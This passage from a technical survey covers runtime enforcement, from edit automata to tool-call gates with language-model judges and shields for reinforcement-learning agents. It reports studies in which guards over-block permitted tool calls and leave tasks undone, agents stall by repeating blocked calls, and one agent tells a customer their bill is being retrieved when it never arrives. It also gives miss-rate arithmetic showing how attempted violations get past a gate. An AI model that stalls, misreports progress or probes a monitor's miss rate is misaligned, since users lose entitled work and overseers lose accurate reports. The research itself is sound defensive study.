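An automaton could therefore release its buffer at each checkpoint, and it would pass the run o₁ o₂ c₁ o₃ c₂ … unchanged. If the system opens resource 1 and then does nothing relevant again, however, the resource stays open. Nothing was open at the start, so the first action completes a checkpoint and the automaton releases o₁, then withholds everything else forever. This is sound only if we accept finite runs that leave resources open, and the rule was meant to prevent those runs.

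Falcone and colleagues define a runtime property as a pair of sets, one of finite runs and one of infinite runs.

### What happens to an invalid run

Soundness and transparency allow an enforcer to replace a run that breaks the rule with any acceptable one. Bielova and Massacci (2008) showed in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* that this leaves a large gap between the monitors people design and the ones the theorems construct.

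They started from an example in an earlier paper on edit automata by Ligatti and colleagues. In a simple market, a customer can take n apples, pay for n apples, or do other things such as browse. A customer who takes n apples must also pay for n apples. A customer who pays first may browse before taking the apples, but one who takes the apples first must pay immediately afterward. Otherwise the monitor issues a warning and cancels the transaction. The earlier paper gave a hand-drawn edit automaton for this policy and a general theorem with a construction that enforces any property over finite runs.

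As an exercise, Bielova and Massacci tried to prove that the hand-drawn automaton enforces the policy in the sense of the theorem, but could not. They then compared the outputs of the two automata with the output they would expect from the English description.

| The customer attempts | Expected output | Hand-drawn automaton | Constructed automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay 1, take 1 | pay 1, take 1 | take 1, pay 1 | pay 1, take 1 |
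| take 1, pay 2, take 2 | pay 2, take 2 | warn | nothing |
| take 1, browse, pay 2, take 2 | warn, browse, pay 2, take 2 | warn, take 2, pay 2 | nothing |
| pay 1, browse, pay 2, take 2, browse | browse, pay 2, take 2, browse | browse, warn | nothing |

In the first row, the hand-drawn automaton reverses the order of the two actions. Ligatti and colleagues treat the two orders as equivalent, so the automaton is transparent in the looser sense but not in the strict one. Bielova and Massacci consider the expected output in the last row unclear, because the English text does not specify whether one payment may interrupt another.

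The constructed automaton behaves correctly on acceptable runs, but one early violation makes it useless. In the third row, the customer takes an apple without paying for it and then buys two more honestly. The unpaid apple makes the whole run unacceptable, whatever the customer does later. The automaton follows the strategy from the proof and outputs the longest acceptable prefix, which is empty here, so it withholds the honest purchase and everything after it.

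Bielova and Massacci distinguish several kinds of edit automaton to locate the difference:

- *Late automata* always output some prefix of the input, possibly after a delay.
- *All-or-nothing automata* are late automata that, at each step, either release everything they have withheld or withhold the current action too.
- *Ligatti automata* for a property P are all-or-nothing automata that output only acceptable prefixes and release everything whenever the attempted run is acceptable.

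The theorem's construction always produces a Ligatti automaton. The hand-drawn automaton is not even a late automaton, because it can output a warning that the customer never attempted. Bielova and Massacci add that Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi's method for recovering the enforced property from an edit automaton works only for Ligatti automata.

The theorem holds despite their objection, because the constructed automaton is sound and strictly transparent, as claimed. But the objection shows that two enforcers for the same property can treat a customer very differently, and that a designer cannot tell from a proof of enforcement which treatment to expect. Handwritten monitors, such as those written in Polymer, a system Ligatti and colleagues built for this purpose, need not resemble the automata in the proofs. Bielova and Massacci ask how a programmer can know that a handwritten monitor enforces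 the intended policy, and whether it repairs bad runs as the programmer wants. They trace the second problem to the definition of a property, which classifies whole runs as good or bad but does not specify how to repair a bad one.

Falcone and colleagues resolve the ambiguity the other way. They describe transparency as changing the input as little as possible, and suggest that for an unacceptable run this could mean outputting the longest correct prefix. This settles what the enforcer does by making the constructed automaton's behaviour part of the specification, but the honest purchase in the third row is still missing from the output. A better specification for the market would apply to each transaction separately and require the enforcer to drop only the faulty ones.

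### The cost of memory

The automaton in the original proof has infinitely many states, one for every history. Bielova and Massacci give a construction that a programmer could implement. They describe the rule with a *policy automaton*, which has finitely many states, some of them accepting. It accepts finite runs that end in an accepting state and infinite runs that visit accepting states infinitely often. Any property described this way is a renewal property, because each visit to an accepting state marks an acceptable prefix.

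The enforcer follows the same arrows and keeps a queue of withheld actions:

1. If the next arrow leads to an accepting state, it releases the queue and the current action.
2. If the arrow leads to any other state, it adds the action to the queue.
3. If there is no arrow, it moves to a dead state and suppresses everything from then on.

The policy automaton for P⁺ needs three states. It begins in Start, which is accepting. A w moves it from Start to Carrying, which is not accepting, and any further w keeps it there. A d moves it from either state to Delivered, which is accepting and which it never leaves. Neither Start nor Carrying has an arrow for h. The enforcer queues every w that arrives before the first d, and empties the queue when that d arrives.

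Some renewal properties have no policy automaton. For example, the rule about undoing steps after a failure is a safety property, and hence a renewal property, but it needs unlimited memory.

Even when the number of states is finite, the queue has no fixed limit, and no strictly transparent enforcer for P⁺ can avoid this. Suppose an enforcer had only n states and no queue. It cannot output anything while the courier has attempted only w's, because releasing them alone would be unsound if the courier stopped there, and inserting a d would change some later acceptable run. Of the n + 1 runs consisting of one w, two w's, and so on up to n + 1 w's, two different runs, with i and j w's, must leave the enforcer in the same state. If the courier then attempts d, the enforcer produces the same output in both cases, but transparency requires i w's before the d in one case and j in the other.

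An enforcer with a queue of fixed length k has no room left when the courier attempts w for the (k + 1)-th time. It can discard the run, which enforces the stricter rule that nothing becomes visible unless the courier's first delivery comes within k + 1 steps. Or it can drop some of the w's and release the rest with the delivery. This violates strict transparency, but it satisfies the looser version if the number of waiting steps before a delivery doesn't matter. In that case the enforcer doesn't need a queue, because it can suppress every w before the first d and then release the d alone.

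## What is left when actions cannot be held back or undone?

Buffering works only if the system can carry on as if a withheld action had happened. Ligatti and colleagues observe that email does not meet this condition. A monitor cannot hold back an email until it has checked whether the program misuses the reply, because no reply comes until the email is sent. The same is true of any action whose consequences the system needs before it can continue.

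An enforcer cannot hold back a robot's movement without affecting what the robot does next. If it withholds the courier robot's first step down the corridor, the courier stays at the door, its camera still shows the door, and it chooses its next step from there. As before, the enforcer cannot prevent the courier from waiting. The enforcer also cannot insert some actions. Ligatti and colleagues mention actions that require a secret key the enforcer does not have.

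### Four degrees of control

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) sorts actions by whether the monitor can block them and whether it can add them. The last column applies these classes to a courier that its enforcer can stop but not steer.

| Class | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor add it? | Example | Courier's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | opening a file | none |
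| Suppressible | yes | no | sending an email | h and d |
| Insertable | no | yes | a delay before a request | w |
| Observable | no | no | a clock tick | none |

The two papers use "suppress" differently. Ligatti and colleagues mean hiding an action from the outside world while the program continues, so they call email unsuppressible. Khoury and Hallé mean only preventing the action, so they call email suppressible. Both accept that a monitor can block an email but cannot buffer it.

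A monitor that must leave acceptable runs exactly as they are has three strategies, and each needs a different kind of control:

- It can withhold actions and release them later, if every action it withholds is controllable.
- It can cut the run off before a violation, if the next action is suppressible or controllable.
- If only one acceptable continuation is left, it can stop the system and produce that continuation itself, as long as all the remaining actions are insertable or controllable.

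Schneider's theorem is the special case in which every action is suppressible, and the edit-automaton theorem is the case in which every action is controllable. If every action is only observable, the monitor can enforce only the property that accepts all runs. Khoury and Hallé also prove that giving the monitor more control over an action never makes an enforceable property unenforceable.

When some actions are controllable and others are not, a buffering monitor can enforce a rule about acquiring and releasing a resource only if it can control every action between the two. If the program sends even one email in between that the monitor cannot hold back or undo, the monitor cannot enforce the rule.

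For the courier, partial control removes even the all-or-nothing guarantee. The buffering automaton for P⁺ kept its output empty until the first delivery, but here the first w reaches the outside world at once. If the courier then stops for good, the output is a run without a delivery, which violates P⁺, and the enforcer can't add the missing d. It can still enforce the hazard clause, because it can block h.

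Khoury and Hallé also consider looser versions of transparency. Under one, a monitor may add actions but must keep everything the program does. It can enforce "every opened file is eventually closed" by closing the remaining files before the program ends. It can also enforce some safety properties, such as "never two a's in a row", by adding a different action after each a.

If the monitor can instead delete any action but add none, every property that accepts the empty run becomes enforceable, because the monitor can delete everything. Khoury and Hallé concede that this may not be particularly useful, and take it as an argument for a stricter definition. They suggest that a practical monitor should remove only the offending actions from a bad run.

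In industrial control, a monitor can control the important actions. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, study the small computers that run pumps and centrifuges. Each controller repeats a cycle of reading sensors, computing and sending commands, and stops with an error if a cycle exceeds a fixed time limit, so a monitor can't wait indefinitely for a correct command. Their monitor runs on separate hardware between the controller and the machinery, where it suppresses incorrect commands and issues correct ones itself. Beyond soundness and transparency, Lanotte and colleagues also require that the monitor never introduce a deadlock.

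### A gate in front of tool calls

Language-model agents are programs in which a language model chooses which software tools to call, for example to send an email, transfer money or edit a file. Many of these calls have irreversible effects, so developers add a guardrail that checks each call before it executes. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a preprint under review, Ray (2026) asks which rules such a guardrail can enforce.

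The paper's model is a *gate*. It reads the record of calls that have already taken effect and the call the agent now proposes, and it may also consult a judge on questions such as whether an email contains personal data. It then allows the call, blocks it or substitutes another. A blocked call has no external effect, and the agent can then propose another. The gate must be strictly transparent, meaning that if the agent's proposals satisfy the rule, the gate's output must match them at every step, so it can't delay anything.

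The gate's memory consists of a finite set of states, a few registers that store data values, and counters. To enforce a limit of $500 per recipient per day, it keeps a counter for each recipient and day. If a recipient has received $300 that day and the agent proposes another $150, the gate allows it and the counter rises to $450. The gate would then block a transfer of $100 but allow one of $50.

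Ray's main theorem assumes that the judge is always right. It states that a gate can enforce a rule that at least one run satisfies if and only if

- the rule is a safety property, and
- a memory of this kind can distinguish the rule's bad prefixes from all other finite sequences.

To enforce such a rule, the gate blocks exactly the calls that would complete a bad prefix. The proof that no other rules are enforceable follows the earlier argument about stop-only enforcers.

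A gate has more options than Schneider's enforcer, but none of them lets a transparent gate stop a violating run that has no bad prefix. A gate can refuse one call and let the agent continue, but a transparent gate cannot refuse any call while the run is still repairable. It cannot substitute another call, for the same reason. Random decisions do not help either, because a transparent gate must allow each repairable call with probability one, and so it allows the whole violating run with probability one.

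The written proof has a gap because Ray defines soundness as never letting a bad prefix through. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so by that definition a gate that allows everything would enforce every liveness property, and the theorem would be false. The argument works if soundness means that the output belongs to the property, as Ligatti and colleagues define it.

### Pay, then confirm

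Ray uses the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm" to distinguish gates from edit automata. An edit automaton withholds each payment until a confirm arrives and then releases both, so a payment that is never confirmed never goes out.

A gate must allow or block the payment at once. Blocking it alters the acceptable run in which the agent pays and then confirms. If the gate allows it and the agent never confirms, the run violates the rule and the money is gone. Replacing the payment with a different action also alters the acceptable run, and replacing it with an equivalent payment leaves the same problem.

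The example depends on one confirm settling all earlier payments. If each payment needed its own confirm, the buffering automaton would also fail on overlapping payments, as it did on overlapping resources.

The edit automaton's advantage also requires that the confirm can arrive while the payment is on hold. A receipt from the payee's bank can't, because the bank issues it only after the payment is made. An approval from the user can, but then a designer could simply require it before the payment. "No pay before a confirm" is a safety property that a gate can enforce. It prevents payments without approval, but does not ensure that any payment is ever made.

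### When the judge can be wrong

A gate can check a spending cap exactly, but it needs a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether an email contains personal data. The judge gives each proposed call a score, and the gate blocks the call if the score reaches a threshold. Two error rates describe the result:

- the *miss rate* is the share of violating calls that the gate allows;
- the *false-block rate* is the share of harmless calls that it blocks.

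Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, identifies the rule with the fewest false blocks for any given miss rate. Ray concludes that no wrapper or combination of rules using the same information can do better. The chance of at least one miss also grows with the number of attempted violations. If an agent attempts 20 violations during a run and the gate misses each with probability 5%, independently of the others, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

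A designer may therefore want a certificate that at most a fraction δ of runs will contain a violation. Ray obtains one with a method called conformal risk control. The designer collects n examples of violating calls, has the judge score them, and sets the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌊(n + 1) δ / H⌋

and H is the maximum number of calls in a run. The brackets mean rounding down. The guarantee holds on average over runs and over samples of examples, provided that the agent's violations are statistically like the examples.

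If k is 0, there is no such score and the gate blocks every call. The certificate remains valid because no unsafe call gets through. At δ = 5%, k is 0 with fewer than 19 examples for a single call and fewer than 399 for runs of 20 calls, although Ray also describes a version that calibrates on whole runs and avoids the division by H.

### How often the certified gates blocked everything

Ray tested 23 judges on AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, with 97 user requests as the harmless items and 35 malicious instructions as the violations. Each judge rated every item from 0 to 100. The chance that a judge scored a random violation above a random harmless item ranged from 66% to 86%. Ray then repeatedly split the items in half, set the threshold on one half and measured errors on the other.

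At δ = 5%, the certified gate blocked everything for all 23 judges, because each half contained only 17 or 18 violations and k was therefore 0. At δ = 10%, k was 1, which put the threshold at the lowest score of any violation in that half, so one violation that the judge scored as harmless was enough to lower it. With the model Gemma-2-9B as judge, the gate missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

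Ray reports the block-everything results as vacuous. They partly reflect the small sample, and the judges saw only short instructions without the history of a run. On a separate set of 60 tool calls with a 10% target, the gate blocked 3% of harmless calls with a judge of 7 billion parameters, 58% with one of 3 billion, and all of them with one of half a billion.

### What blocking did to finished tasks

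Ray also ran an agent with the gate in place, using Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The agent attempted 949 AgentDojo episodes once without a gate, once with a gate that used a 3-billion-parameter judge and a threshold of 0.5, and once with a gate that used a 7-billion-parameter judge and a threshold of 0.7. The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed, with the share of calls the gate blocked in brackets.

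| Task set | Episodes | No gate | 7B judge | 3B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 38.2% | 39.6% (32%) | 37.5% (91%) |
| Slack | 105 | 21.9% | 12.4% (35%) | 16.2% (60%) |
| Travel | 140 | 10.7% | 9.3% (0%) | 6.4% (62%) |
| Workspace | 560 | 26.4% | 26.4% (3%) | 16.3% (85%) |
| All | 949 | 25.4% | 24.3% (12%) | 18.0% (78%) |

Instructions planted in the episodes to mislead the agent succeeded 45 times without a gate and 4 times with the 3B judge as the gate. That gate prevented harm, but it also cut completed tasks by more than a quarter. In the workspace tasks, no planted instruction succeeded with or without a gate, yet the gate reduced the number of completed tasks from about 148 to about 91.

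Small differences in the table mean little. On the travel tasks, the completion rate with the 7B judge differed by more than a point from the run without a gate, even though the judge blocked no calls. The share of blocked calls also doesn't reliably predict how much the completion rate falls. On the banking tasks, the gate blocked 91% of calls and the rate barely fell. The agent completes only a quarter of its tasks even without a gate, so these results are a weak basis for predictions about stronger agents.

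Ray also proves that records of unguarded runs are not enough to predict the downsides of adding a gate. The proof uses two imaginary systems that make two calls each. In both, the first call is a violation with probability q, and the judge's score carries no information. If the gate allows the first call, the second is harmless in both systems. If the gate blocks it, system A proposes a harmless second call, while system B proposes a violation with probability p.

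A gate that must never miss a violation has to block the first call in both systems. It can then allow the second call in A but must block it in B. On average, it blocks 1 − q harmless calls in A and (1 − q) + (1 − p) in B. Without a gate, the two systems behave identically.

A gate can block fewer harmless calls by remembering what it has already blocked. For another two-call model, in which at most 5% of runs may contain a violation, Ray calculated that the best gate blocks an average of 0.55 harmless calls per run if it remembers its earlier decision and the score behind it, and 0.86 if it uses only the current score and the step number.

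### Guarded agents that stall

*MENTOR* (2026) reports that agents commonly stall after a refusal, repeating the blocked call or trying other blocked calls until their budget runs out. It also reports that a rule-based guard called AgentSpec blocked a request to book business class in 13 of 20 runs without telling the agent what to do instead. In 5 runs the agent booked no flight. Another guard, DynaGuard, uses a language model as judge, which receives the calls that were executed but not those it blocked. In one case it blocked 50 calls in a row, on the grounds that the agent had to ask the user for confirmation before doing anything.

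Explaining the refusal helps a little. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compared a bare refusal with one that states the missing requirement, across five models. The explanation reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some refused actions should never happen, so low recovery is not always a failure.

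*TACT-Bench* (2026) lists the calls that each task authorises, so it can separate justified refusals from mistaken ones. One of its guards, Policy-Guard, holds a call until the agent has completed a checklist, which may include asking the user for confirmation. In 1,242 harmless episodes, it delayed 175 authorised calls and never approved another 147. Those 147 calls occurred in 101 episodes, 100 of which failed. Some of these 100 would probably have failed anyway, since 91 harmless episodes failed without any guard, compared with 174 with Policy-Guard.

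Without labels marking blocked calls as harmful or harmless, their number does not show how much harm a guard prevented. *POLAR* (2026) had no such labels for the 1,745 calls its own guard blocked. It found that 48% were stopped by a rule that blocks by default when a call has external side effects. The guard also blocked too many of the returns and exchanges that customers had asked for.

Sometimes the rules leave no permitted way to do the task. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) deliberately built such a case in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*. They restricted a banking agent based on GPT-4o to the steps permitted by a finite automaton, and deleted the step that led to the customer's bill. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. In eight sessions of 60 turns each, the automaton rejected between 17 and 46 attempted steps per session. At the fifth turn of one session,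 the agent was still replying that the system was retrieving the billing details. The automaton prevented every forbidden step, but the customer never got the bill.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested one model in a few sessions, and the failure to serve the customer was built into the design. Their experiment shows how a run can obey every rule and still fail at its task, but not how often this happens in practice.

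The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) limit such loops. They can pass a call, block it or return corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries without fixing the problem, they block the call permanently and alert a human, who receives the full history of the run. Ray's theorem covers this kind of escalation only if the human always responds with a safe action, and if nobody answers the alert, the call stays blocked.

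## What does a shield on a learning agent guarantee, and why can the agent still get nowhere?

A reinforcement learner chooses its actions using a policy, a rule it adjusts to earn more reward. A shield limits those choices as a gate limits tool calls, but it also has a model of the environment, so it can refuse an action that does no harm itself but leads to a state where harm may be unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Alshiekh and colleagues, describes what later authors call the classical shield.

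### Computing a shield by hand

Suppose the courier robot works in a row of six places.

| S | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| storeroom | dry floor | dry floor | dry floor, recipient's door | wet ramp | deep water |

The courier can move left, move right or wait, and in cell 3 it can also deliver the parcel. The storeroom door locks behind it, so in S it can only wait. On the ramp its wheels may slip, and then it rolls into the water whatever it tries to do. Entering the water counts as h, delivering the parcel as d, and everything else as w. The shield should enforce the hazard clause, "no h before the first d".

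1. *Write the rule as a safety automaton.* It has the states Carrying, Delivered and Ruined. From Carrying, d leads to Delivered, h leads to Ruined, and w changes nothing. The automaton never leaves Delivered or Ruined. Only Ruined is unsafe.
2. *Model the environment.* The model lists the places that may follow each place and action. It can leave out how often the wheels slip and anything irrelevant to the rule, such as the colour of the walls, but it must include everything relevant that could happen.
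3. *Combine the two into a game.* Each state of the game pairs a place with an automaton state, for example (3, Carrying). The system chooses an action, and the environment chooses among the outcomes that the model permits. The system wins if the game never reaches Ruined.
4. *Find the winning region.* These are the states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. Start with every state except Ruined, and delete any state in which every action may lead out of the set. This removes (4, Carrying), because the robot may slip whichever action it takes. Then check again. Moving right from (3, Carrying) may now lead out of the set, but the other actions there do not, so the state stays and the procedure ends.
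5. *List the allowed actions.* In each state of the winning region, the shield allows exactly the actions whose every possible outcome lies in the winning region.

In symbols, let Post(g, a) be the set of states that may follow state g after action a. Step 4 computes

W₀ = all states except Ruined, and Wᵢ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wᵢ : some action a has Post(g, a) ⊆ Wᵢ}

until the set W stops shrinking. The shield then allows {a : Post(g, a) ⊆ W} in each state g of W.

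| State | Allowed actions | Refused actions |
|---|---|---|
| (S, Carrying) | wait | none |
| (1, Carrying) | left, wait, right | none |
| (2, Carrying) | left, wait, right | none |
| (3, Carrying) | left, wait, deliver | right |
| any place, Delivered | all | none |

In cell 3, the shield blocks a move to the right before the delivery and allows it afterwards, so the game has to track the automaton state.

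The ramp is not a hazard, so a monitor that only reported violations would give no warning until the robot was in the water. The shield has to act one step earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before it reaches the edge.

They also worked out a shield for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one or two litres per second, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because up to six litres could flow in before the valve may close again. The game for this tank has 602 states.

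### What the construction guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no run of an agent with such a shield violates the rule. This holds from the first step of training. They assume that the run starts in the winning region and that the real environment does only what the model permits. In the game, any outcome the model excludes counts as a win for the system, so the guarantee no longer holds if one occurs.

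The shield also always leaves the agent at least one action, because step 4 deleted every state that had no action certain to stay in the winning region.

Finally, the shield interferes as little as possible. If it blocks an action, then in some environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, taking that action would lead to a violation of the rule with positive probability, whatever the agent did later. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this by constructing an environment in which every outcome the model permits has a positive probability. After a blocked action, the environment can force a violation. Because the rule is a safety property, the violation happens within finitely many steps, so it has a positive probability in the constructed environment.

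The shield's interference is therefore minimal only relative to its model. If the ramp in the real building has dried out, the shield still keeps the courier off it until somebody updates the model.

None of these guarantees covers delivery. The system wins the game by staying out of Ruined forever, which a courier can do by never moving.

### Filtering choices or overruling them

A pre-shield lists the allowed actions in advance, so it requires a learning algorithm that can accept the list. A post-shield replaces the agent's refused choices and works with any learning algorithm, even with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield.

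A post-shield needs a rule for choosing the substitute action. The original construction uses an arbitrary but fixed allowed action. The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield executes the first one it allows. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) mentions three other options: a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, and the allowed action to which the agent assigns the highest value.

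Substitution also complicates learning, because the agent proposed one action and the environment responded to another. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to score the rejected proposal. The designer can penalize it so that the agent learns to avoid it, or give it the same reward as the substitute. With the second method, rejected actions can become part of the agent's final policy, since they do no harm as long as the shield replaces them.

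Learning algorithms can still converge under a shield, because the environment and the shield together behave like another environment with fewer options. An algorithm that finds an optimal policy in ordinary environments also finds one here, provided that the agent can observe the shield's state and the rule for choosing substitute actions does not change over time. But an agent following that policy may maximize its reward without reaching its goal.

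### Three couriers that obey the rule and never deliver

One courier stops in cell 2 and waits forever. The shield must allow every w, because minimal interference lets it block only unsafe actions, and waiting in cell 2 is safe. Forbidding the wait action would not help, since the courier could then shuttle between cells 1 and 2 forever.

Another courier drives into the storeroom and the door locks, after which no sequence of actions leads to a delivery. But (S, Carrying) belongs to the winning region because the courier can stay dry there forever, so a minimally interfering shield for the hazard clause must let it enter.

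Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) describe a similar situation for a learning agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. One region of the agent's environment contains neither harm nor the goal, a second always leads to the goal, and a third carries a small risk of disaster. An agent that starts by acting at random enters the second region in only a third of its attempts. Carr and colleagues note that a shield cannot by itself force an agent to visit its goal. Their shields do keep the agent out of dead ends, but computing them requires a specification that includes the goal.

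A third courier stands in cell 3 and proposes to move right at every step. Its post-shield always substitutes "wait", so the output is w forever, although the courier is at the recipient's door. A pre-shield would prevent this loop by leaving "right" off the list of allowed actions, but the courier could still choose to wait. If the courier instead ranked its actions, the parcel would arrive as long as "deliver" came before "left" and "wait". A post-shield that picked uniformly at random among the three allowed actions would deliver the parcel with probability one third each time the courier proposed "right".

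Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, observe that existing shields commonly choose a random safe action or a fixed fallback, which ignores how the choice affects later performance. Their shield simulates safe continuations and uses them to update the agent's estimates of how good each action is. In small grid environments, looking only a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best path. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead requires the shield to prevent loops.

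### Reward supplies the push

Since the shield does not push the courier towards the door, the reward has to. A learner typically maximises the expected value of its *return*

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the courier gets a reward of 1 for its first delivery and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. From cell 1 it can move right twice and then deliver, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. If it waits ten steps first, the return falls to about 0.28, and if it waits forever, the return is 0. An agent that has learned the optimal policy therefore delivers without waiting.

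Without discounting (γ = 1), a delivery is worth 1 no matter when it happens. In cell 3, "wait now and deliver later" is therefore worth as much as "deliver now". The same tie arises at every later step, so a courier that always breaks the tie by waiting never delivers, even if all its value estimates are correct.

Discounting can also discourage progress. Suppose the courier earns 0.01 per step for standing on a charging pad and 1 for delivering, which ends the run. With γ = 0.9, standing on the pad forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, while a delivery 22 steps away is worth 0.9²² ≈ 0.098. The optimal policy is therefore to stay on the pad, and a learner that converges to it will never deliver.

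Designers can penalize waiting. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's environments, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for getting caught by an adversary and −0.01 for every step. If the discount factor γ were 0.99 and a run could last forever, standing still forever would give a discounted return of −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, the same as getting caught immediately.

Penalties for rejected proposals have a narrower effect. They teach the courier in cell 3 to stop proposing "right", but they do not make "wait" or the storeroom any less attractive. They also don't reliably teach the agent to be safe without a shield. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a two-player version of the computer game Snake with no shield, a shield that only blocked actions, or a shield that also gave a negative reward for each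 blocked action. Shielded agents performed better during learning in all cases. But in most experiments, when the shield was removed, their final policies were less safe than those of agents that had never had one, with or without the penalties. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

Carr and colleagues got a more optimistic result by switching the shield off gradually. This gave the agent time to learn to imitate the shield, and the agent remained safe. The two studies used different environments and different ways of removing the shield, so they don't show that agents in general can do without one.

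### What the experiments found

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings in 2017. In a 9 by 9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. In a 15 by 9 grid, it had to avoid a moving opponent. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds, respectively. Only the agents without a shield received negative rewards. The shielded agents also tended to learn faster, because the learner could update its estimates for several actions at once.

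In the larger grid, only the agent that submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the shortest path. Agents that submitted a single action or received penalties learned a longer path. The shield kept all the agents safe, so the difference came from how they learned.

The other 2017 tests gave similar results. A simulated car without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while a shielded car never crashed. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score. On the water tank, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but the shielded ones did so sooner.

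In all of these tasks, the reward encouraged the agent to do its job. The car, for example, earned a positive reward for each step in the right direction around the block. The results therefore show that an agent can make progress with a shield, but not that the shield causes the progress.

Pranger and Könighofer's tools make such tests much easier to set up. *MiniGridSafe* is a collection of small grid environments with slippery tiles and moving adversaries, and it automatically generates the model that a shield needs. *TempestPy* computes the shield and connects it to standard learning software. Pranger and Könighofer compared pre-shielded agents with unshielded ones in two environments, averaging five training runs for each setting.

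In the first environment, the agent had to reach a goal beside lava, and on slippery tiles it slipped north or south with probability 0.1. The shield blocked actions whose risk exceeded a threshold, set to either 0.01 or 0.001. With either threshold, the agents earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

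In the second environment, an adversary patrolled the grid, and the shield treated it as an opponent that always made the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and the number of captures kept rising. The shield helped with the task here because a captured agent cannot reach the goal, and the step cost discouraged the shielded agent from just staying out of the adversary's way.

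Shields can reduce performance when their model is uncertain. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the designer knows the environment's probabilities. The method estimates each probability from samples, computes an interval that contains the true value with high confidence, and builds a shield that is safe for every value in the intervals. The paper tests it on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action.

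With few samples, the probability intervals are wide, so the shield blocks many actions. The agents met the safety requirement but earned low rewards. With more samples, their rewards approached those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest sample sizes left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the requirement. A shield that used single best estimates instead of intervals often earned high rewards, but it frequently missed the safety requirement with small and moderate samples. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured safety on 15 episodes for each of three random seeds, which is too few to detect small differences, so the case for the robust shield depends mainly on the proof.

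*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that learn only from recorded data. In randomly generated environments with small datasets, shielded agents learned cautious policies that earned just above zero reward. They still did better than unshielded agents trained on the same data, especially in the worst 1% of cases. Their advantage shrank as the datasets grew, but they needed less data than unshielded agents to reach the same performance.

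The agent's own training can also provide more data. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its model as the agent explores. In most environments, it allowed about as many violations as a shield that used the true model.

### When a small risk is acceptable

The classical shield blocks every action that could lead to harm, however unlikely. In a building where every route has a slight chance of a puddle, no such shield exists, because the courier has no winning region to stay in. An alternative is to require that the probability of ever ruining the parcel stay below a limit, such as 20%.

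Many probabilistic shields check each action separately. They compute the lowest risk the agent can still achieve and block an action that raises it too much. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows why this does not enforce a limit on the risk of the whole run. Its example can be restated with a courier whose journey has three legs. On each of the first two legs, the courier can take a safe route or a shortcut that has a 10% chance of ruining the parcel. The third leg has a 10% risk whatever the courier does.

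| Route | Probability of ruining the parcel |
|---|---|
| Two safe routes | 10% |
| One shortcut | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| Two shortcuts | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% |

Suppose the limit is 20% and the shield allows any action that at most doubles the lowest achievable risk. At each of the first two legs, the lowest achievable risk is 10%, and the shortcut raises the risk to 19%. The shield therefore allows both shortcuts, and the total risk exceeds the limit. A correct shield has to record whether the courier has already taken a shortcut.

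Even a shield with memory cannot always be both safe and maximally permissive. A safe shield keeps every agent within the limit, and a maximally permissive shield never changes the actions of an agent that already stays within it. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield is both.

Suppose a lift takes the courier to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability. Each floor has a dry route and a flooded route, and the flooded route always ruins the parcel. The limit is 50%.

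| Plan for floor 1 | Plan for floor 2 | Probability of ruin | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | dry | 0% | yes |
| flooded | dry | 50% | yes |
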